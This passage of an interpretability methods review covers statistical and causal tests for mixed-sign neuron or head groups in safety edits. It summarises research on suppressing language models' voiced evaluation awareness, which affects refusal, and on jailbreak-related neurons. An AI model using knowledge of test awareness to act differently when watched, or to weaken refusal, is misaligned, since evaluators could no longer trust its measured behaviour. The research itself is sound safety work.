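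*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares neuron activations in sentences that mention a test with activations elsewhere in the same reasoning. It ranks neurons by the absolute difference, in standard deviations, so the selected group includes both neurons that become more active and ones that become less active.

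Their edit sets each neuron to its average outside the sentences about tests. This lowers the neurons that had risen and raises those that had fallen, so it handles both kinds of correlation. It undoes changes that promote the behaviour and changes that oppose it, without distinguishing between them. Even so, editing 5,000 neurons reduced the rate of voiced awareness to at most 1.4 percent, from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent depending on the model and benchmark. Editing random neurons had little effect.

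In QwQ-32B, the edit also reduced refusals, even on questions where the model did not write about being tested with or without the edit. Feng and colleagues looked at these questions separately to check whether the model refused less only because it had stopped writing about being tested. Editing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on them from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for random neurons.

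They found that many of the neurons' write directions align with a refusal direction. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a feed-forward block's output, and r is a refusal direction of length 1, they can keep the refusal component intact by using

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

For example, if Δ = (−2, −5) and r = (1, 0), the modified change is (0, −5), so the edit alters everything except the output along r. Removing the change along r restored about half of the lost refusals while voiced awareness stayed low. The missing text about tests accounted for at most 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals. The remaining 39 to 47 percent came from unvoiced awareness or other internal changes.

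A researcher who used the original edit to estimate how a model behaves outside tests could therefore mistake the edit's direct damage to refusal for the model's natural behaviour. Editing fewer neurons reduces this risk. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, editing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced voiced awareness and left refusal almost unchanged. The projection is only a partial solution because it protects the block's total output along one direction, and refusal may depend on others. It also does not show which neurons support refusal.

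### Which results depend on uniform groups

If one of these groups contained components with opposing effects, that would undermine the claim that every component in the group has the same role. It could also make the edit less reliable on new prompts, where the balance between the opposing effects may differ. The measured effect of the edit would still be valid, because the researchers observed it in the edited model.

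| Edit | How it handles direction | What opposing components would do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with persona features | Tests each latent in both directions | The tests should exclude them |
| BLOCK-EM | Tests each latent and penalizes one direction | No harm, if their labels are correct |
| Zeroing rows that favour compliance | Clips an attribution score, then tests the group | Weaken the edit |
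| Zeroing refusal-suppressing heads | Uses a signed probe score, then tests the group | Weaken the edit |
| Freezing the SafeSeek circuit | Does not separate directions | Little or no harm |
| Resetting evaluation-awareness neurons | Gives each neuron its own target | Weaken the edit, with possible side effects |

BLOCK-EM guards best against mixing components with opposing effects, because it tests each latent in two models and then uses the direction it found. The persona-feature results are nearly as reliable in this respect, though they leave out latents whose activation falls during harmful fine-tuning. The row and head edits could include a minority of components that have the opposite effect. The edits' large effects show that these components do not dominate, but leaving them out might achieve the same safety with fewer side effects.

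Safety edits are most at risk when they apply the same multiplier to every component in a group chosen without regard to whether each component's causal effect is positive or negative. Contrastive neuron attribution, perturbation probing and the H-Neurons experiments all edit this way.

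## Tests that show whether a selected group is mixed

A researcher can check whether the components in a group have effects in the same direction before applying one multiplier to all of them. The table lists six tests, roughly in order of the compute they need for a group of k components. A run is one forward pass on one prompt, and the counts exclude the run of the intact model that the tests share.

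| Test | Runs per prompt | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign of the attribution score | 2, plus a backward pass | An estimated sign for every component | Signs that are wrong because the network's response curves |
| Remove each member alone | k | A signed effect with an interval | Backups and interactions |
| Remove the promoting members, the opposing members, then both | 3 | The strength of each side, and their interaction | Wrongly labelled members within a side |
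| Remove members one by one without restoring any | k | A curve that turns where opposing members enter | Whether a turn comes from opposition or interaction |
| Push each member up and down | 2k | Whether the two pushes have opposite effects | Effects at other strengths |
| Repeat with other prompts, replacement values and partners | About k per condition | The conditions under which each sign holds | Conditions nobody tried |

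Removing the two sides separately takes few runs, but it requires the signs from the single removals.

### Keeping the sign of the score

Attribution methods already compute a sign for every component, so keeping it requires no extra computation. If some of a group's strongest members have positive estimates and others have negative ones, the group is probably mixed.

Attribution estimates are most reliable for strong components. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution with exact patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods' top-20 lists overlapped by 95 percent, and their scores had a correlation of 0.983. The rank correlation was only 0.60, so attribution was much worse at ordering the many weak heads.

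Zhang and Wang offer a way to find doubtful estimates without patching. They add a curvature term to the attribution estimate and define a reliability score:

R = |curvature term| / |attribution estimate|

If the estimate is +0.2 and the curvature term is −0.3, the corrected estimate is −0.1 and R, the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate, is 1.5. The correction changes the estimate's sign whenever the two terms have opposite signs and R is above 1. Computing R takes about three times as long as a backward pass. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with R above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those that were off by more than half their own size. Only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that far off, so R is better for choosing which components to patch than for rejecting them.

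A component's effect can have the predicted direction but be too small to change the model's output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied calculations in which models write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the head with the largest direct contribution to the error added 0.36 logits to the wrong symbol's lead. Ablating this head on 147 new errors reduced the average lead of 5.19 logits by 0.17, as predicted in direction, but corrected none of the errors.

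### Measuring each member on new prompts

The most direct test is to remove each member alone and measure its signed effect. None of the five checks that Cavus and colleagues ran on hallucination neurons did this. The test must use different prompts from those used for selection, because the components that score highest on one set of prompts do so partly by chance.

A small effect can easily be measured with the wrong sign. Suppose measured effects follow a bell curve around the true effect. The table shows what happens with 95 percent intervals at different ratios of the true effect to the standard error.

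| True effect ÷ standard error | Measured sign is wrong | Interval excludes zero | Wrong sign when the interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 5% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 52% | Under 0.1% |

If most of the components have tiny effects, an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of an effect's direction. The statistics paper *False discovery rates* recommends asking how likely it is that the sign assigned to an effect is wrong, rather than whether the effect is exactly zero. Its local false sign rate is the probability, given the data, that calling an effect positive or negative is a mistake. The calculation uses the estimated spread of all the effects, so it requires stronger evidence when most of them are small.

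Testing many components also makes some inert ones appear to have a positive or negative effect. If 20 components are inert, an average of one will have a 95 percent interval that excludes zero. If all 384 heads of Pythia-410M were inert, about 19 would. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of tests. For 20 components, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors on either side.

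This correction requires more prompts, but not in proportion to the number of components. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) bound the error of the attribution scores they use to shortlist heads. At 95 percent confidence, the bound for all 384 heads requires about 2.6 times as many prompt pairs as the bound for one head.

Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so researchers who keep adding prompts until an effect's sign looks clear will reach that conclusion too often. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid when researchers check results as they go and change which candidates they test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the expected share of false discoveries among selected SAE latents, at 10 percent for a set of 129. However, it tests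 whether latents are associated with labels, so a correctly selected latent may still oppose the behaviour.

Components whose intervals include zero need a separate label, such as "undetermined", because they are not necessarily inert. A researcher can call a component inert only if its interval lies entirely within a range too small to matter, such as ±0.05 logits.

Counting how often a method predicts the right sign can also mislead. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), 27 measured patch effects were positive and 55 were negative, so always guessing "negative" would be right 67 percent of the time. The paper therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two signs, on which that guess scores 50 percent. The paper also warns that switching to a test of signs after a test of average effects has failed changes the question.

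### Errors in the ablation itself

These statistics don't help if the code removes the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined this and other problems in GPT-2 small. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to select heads and another 100 to test them.

GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's twelve heads, then mixes them by multiplying them by a matrix called the output projection. Zeroing one head's slice removes only that head if done before the projection, because a slice of the same size afterwards contains part of what every head contributed. Huang found existing code that was supposed to ablate single heads but zeroed the slice after the projection.

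Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, so signs measured with the wrong version would be nearly useless. Huang's code checks that the ablation zeroes exactly one head's slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest unchanged.

Accuracy can hide one side of a mixed group when it is close to zero or 100 percent. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic problems correctly, so ablating heads that promote the right answer could not lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5 percent on the copying task, so ablating heads that oppose the right answer could raise its accuracy by at most half a point. The log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks.

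Using the correct ablation and log-probability, Huang selected the five heads whose removal did the most damage and compared them with random groups of five:

| Heads | Average effect on new examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| 1,000 random groups | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90%) |
| 1,000 random groups from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90%) |

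No random group matched the selected heads. Huang drew the random groups from existing measurements of every head, so the comparison needed no extra runs. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). Some random groups had negative averages, so some of the other heads probably oppose copying.

There was less evidence that the five heads are specific to copying. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.139 more on copying than on arithmetic, which implies that it also fell by about 0.27 on arithmetic. Random groups showed at least as large a difference 7.8 percent of the time. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random groups matched or exceeded it 27.4 percent of the time. A positive signed effect may therefore mean only that the model needs the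 head for many tasks, although the heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test of specificity.

### Removing members in groups

After removing members one at a time to find the sign of each one's effect, the researcher can remove all the promoting members, then all the opposing members, then both groups together. These group removals need a new set of prompts, because if the same data determine both the labels and the group effects, noise alone will make the two groups appear to have opposite effects.

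The three results show how strong each side is and whether the effects add up. Unlike single removals, they can distinguish cancellation from redundancy. A wrongly labelled member may go unnoticed, because the rest of its side can outweigh it. The results should also keep their sign. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports signed faithfulness, so a value below zero means the circuit does worse than the corrupted run.

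Removing members one by one can reveal a mixed group even when the sign of each member's effect is unknown. If all the members promote the behaviour and their effects add, the metric falls at every step. A rise suggests an opposing member, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with 126 latents, but it could also come from an interaction with members already removed. Repeating the removals in several random orders helps to distinguish these explanations. A member probably opposes the behaviour in general if removing it raises the metric wherever it comes in the order, but not if the metric rises only when a particular other member has already been removed.

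A score built from these measurements can drop for reasons other than opposing effects. Li, Khargonekar and Shen add heads to a set one at a time, and the set's score sometimes fell when they added a head. Their score also penalizes a set for having too large an effect, so such a drop does not mean that the added head opposes the others.

### Pushing both ways

A push in each direction gives more information than a removal. BLOCK-EM's induce-and-repair test is a version of this that uses two models. The possible results are:

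| Push down | Push up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Metric falls | Metric rises | The component promotes the behaviour |
| Metric rises | Metric falls | The component opposes the behaviour |
| Metric falls | Metric falls | The pushes damage the model, or the component is already near its best value |
| No change | Metric changes | The component is inactive, or the network clips one of the pushes |

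The sign error in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* is an example of the last case. The code pushed a latent in the wrong direction, into the clipped region, so the latent looked inert even though it could steer its feature. The audit's automated tests caught the mistake.

With the corrected code, removal and steering could give completely different results. In five cases, two features lay on the same axis but pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for both. The latent was active for one feature and never for the other, so removing it had no effect on the second feature. But forcing it to a negative value raised that feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved other features on average.

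Removing a latent tests whether the model is using it on a given prompt, while pushing it tests what the latent could do. These cases come from a toy network with 32 features, and the SAEs never produce negative activations by themselves. For real models, the test should match the planned edit.

Patching can also be done in both directions. Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave a model sequences with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answers. They copied average head outputs from high-count prompts into low-count ones, and from low-count prompts into high-count ones. They report each direction separately because averaging the two can hide a weak result in one.

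### Other prompts, replacement values and partners

A researcher can never try every reasonable variation. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 analyses by varying the selection objective, kind of ablation, source of replacement values, metric, threshold, prompts and random seed. One objective failed to run, which left 15,840. In 52.3 percent of those, the paper's threshold rule accepted no circuit. A practical version of this test is to change one choice at a time and count how many effects keep the same sign.

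Replacement values are worth varying even when the components stay the same. In one set of circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that faithfulness ranked two circuits in the wrong order 24.4 percent of the time with replacement values from other inputs and 46.2 percent of the time with averages.

New prompts should include cases with a different correct answer. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ablated the six heads that most influenced a classifier's correct positive answers. The classifier lost 257 correct positives but gained 50 correct negatives. These heads push the classifier towards "positive", so on balance they promote correct answers on positive examples and oppose them on negative ones.

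A set of components can also fail on prompts that differ from those used to select it only in the order of their symbols. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested sets of eight heads on such prompts, and the recovery scores ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. A score of 1 means that patching fully reproduces the effect of changing the counts, and 0 means that it does no better than not patching. A negative score can mean that patching either overshot the effect or reversed it.

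To test whether a member's effect depends on the others in the group, the researcher measures each opposing member again with the promoting members removed, and vice versa. This would detect a head such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, whose direct effect changes sign when the name movers are removed. Fitting causal head gating several times tests each head alongside more varied sets of other heads.

### Removing many components at once

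Removing components one at a time is slow for a layer with thousands of neurons. Group testing needs fewer runs because it removes many components at once. If removing a group has little effect, the researcher discards all its members. Otherwise, the researcher splits the group in half and tests each half. Finding one important neuron among 1,024 this way takes about 20 tests instead of 1,024.

Selecting groups by the size of their total effect can discard important components when members have opposing effects. Suppose a researcher keeps only groups with an absolute effect of at least 0.5. A neuron with an effect of +0.8 and another with an effect of −0.7 would each pass alone, but their combined effect is only +0.1, so the researcher discards both.

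Mathematicians have studied a stricter version of this problem, in which a test is positive only if the group contains an item of the kind sought and no "inhibitor" (*Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments*, 2014). In *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014), Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated how many tests their method needs. If inhibitors are no more common than the items sought, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of those items, as it would without inhibitors, but if inhibitors are far more common, doubling their number quadruples the tests.

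In a neural network, an opposing neuron usually reduces a group's effect without blocking it. Its role may also depend on the other neurons in the group. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) allows for this with "hybrid" items, which act as inhibitors only under certain conditions.

Random groups avoid much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues patch many random subsets and estimate each component's effect as

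average effect of subsets with the component − average effect of subsets without it

If effects add, the other components contribute equally to both averages, apart from noise, and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The estimate for a promoting neuron therefore reflects its own effect, even if some subsets also contain a strong opposing neuron. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value at the end, but a researcher looking for mixed groups can keep the sign. They also use these subsets to put an upper limit on the effects of components that attribution ranked too low to test. Their alternative, patching fixed blocks, can hide opposing neurons, because two neurons that cancel each other within a block are always patched together.

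### MechaRule

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, applied group testing to language models in a method called MechaRule. Their "neurons" are single entries of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. They studied two behaviours, correct answers to arithmetic problems and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and ran two separate searches:

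- Among prompts where the model shows the behaviour, they looked for neurons whose removal ends it. These neurons promote the behaviour.
- Among prompts where the model does not show it, they looked for neurons whose removal produces it. These neurons oppose the behaviour.

MechaRule looks for neurons that, when removed alone, change the outcome on at least 20 percent of a set of prompts. It repeatedly halves each layer's candidates and discards a group when the upper confidence limit on the group's effect is below 20 percent. The proof that discarding these groups is safe assumes that every group containing a qualifying neuron also reaches the threshold. An opposing neuron in the same group can break that assumption, because removing both can leave the behaviour intact. The first split separates candidates by the sign of their attribution scores, which should reduce such cancellation, but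 only where the signs match the directions of the neurons' causal effects.

Sovrano and colleagues checked the search against the removal of every candidate separately in five pairings of model and task. Adding up their results by direction gives the following totals:

| Neurons | Found by group search | Found among those that change at least 50% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 766 of 972 (79%) | 121 of 121 |
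| Opposing | 25 of 226 (11%) | 8 of 12 |
| All | 791 of 1,198 (66%) | 129 of 133 |

The search used only 2.14 percent of the ablations required for exhaustive testing and found 97 percent of the strongest neurons. But it missed nearly nine in ten opposing neurons, so the resulting list could look uniform.

Sovrano and colleagues observe that removing a group of neurons can do little to turn wrong answers into right ones, even when single neurons have clear effects, but they do not establish why. The neurons' effects may cancel out. Another possible reason is that removing hundreds of neurons together probably damages the model, and a damaged model is unlikely to correct a wrong answer. In either case, a researcher who wants to find opposing components should test them separately or in small groups.

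### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher ranks a model's attention heads by absolute attribution score on 200 prompts and selects the top 20. The metric is a logit difference, and removing a head means replacing its output with its average.

The researcher first removes each head individually on 400 new prompts. Each head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts, so the standard error is 0.6 / √400 = 0.03. After correction for 20 tests, the confidence intervals are ±0.09.

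| Label | Signed effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting (9 heads) | +0.52, +0.41, +0.33, +0.28, +0.22, +0.19, +0.16, +0.14, +0.12 | +2.37 |
| Opposing (6 heads) | −0.48, −0.36, −0.27, −0.20, −0.16, −0.13 | −1.60 |
| Undetermined (5 heads) | +0.07, +0.04, +0.01, −0.03, −0.05 | +0.04 |

Without the correction, the intervals would be ±0.06, and the head at +0.07 would count as promoting. The net-to-gross ratio is 0.19, so the effects should largely cancel if they are additive.

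To find out whether they do, the researcher removes groups of heads on another 400 prompts:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | |
| Nine promoting | 0.90 | +2.10 |
| Six opposing | 4.45 | −1.45 |
| Promoting and opposing | 2.30 | +0.70 |
| Five undetermined | 2.95 | +0.05 |
| All twenty | 2.26 | +0.74 |

The interaction between the promoting and opposing heads is 0.70 − 2.10 + 1.45 = +0.05, so their effects are nearly additive. The small effect of removing all twenty therefore comes from the two groups' effects cancelling. As a control, the researcher removes 19 random groups of nine heads from the same layers as the promoting heads. None has an effect above +0.35.

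Removing the twenty heads one by one, in order of attribution score, also shows that the group is mixed. The logit difference falls from 3.00 to 2.48, rises to 2.96, falls to 2.55 and rises to 2.91.

Next, the researcher removes and then doubles each of the fifteen labelled heads' deviation from its average. Thirteen heads respond as expected from their labels. The other two, the weakest promoting head and the weakest opposing head, each have a clear effect in only one direction. Finally, the researcher repeats the single-head removals with reworded prompts, with replacement values from contrasting prompts, and with the heads of the opposite label removed. One more opposing head has no clear effect on the reworded prompts, but no head's effect changes sign.

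| Step | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attribution | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Each head alone, and the intact model | 400 | 21 | 8,400 |
| Groups of heads, and the intact model | 400 | 6 | 2,400 |
| Random groups | 400 | 19 | 7,600 |
| One by one | 400 | 19 | 7,600 |
| Pushes both ways | 400 | 30 | 12,000 |
| Reworded prompts | 400 | 16 | 6,400 |
| Other replacement values | 400 | 16 | 6,400 |
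| Other partners | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| **Total** | | | **57,200** |

Attribution also takes 200 backward passes. The first three steps, which take 11,200 forward passes, are enough to establish that the group is mixed. The remaining steps show how reliable the individual labels are.

The evidence supports the claim that eight of the twenty heads promote the behaviour and four oppose it under all the conditions tested. Three more have a clear sign only under some conditions, and five remain undetermined. A researcher who wants to weaken the behaviour should remove the nine promoting heads, which lowers the logit difference by 2.10, instead of all twenty, which lowers it by 0.74. To claim that the nine heads are specific to this behaviour, the researcher would still have to measure the effect of removing them on other tasks, as Huang did.
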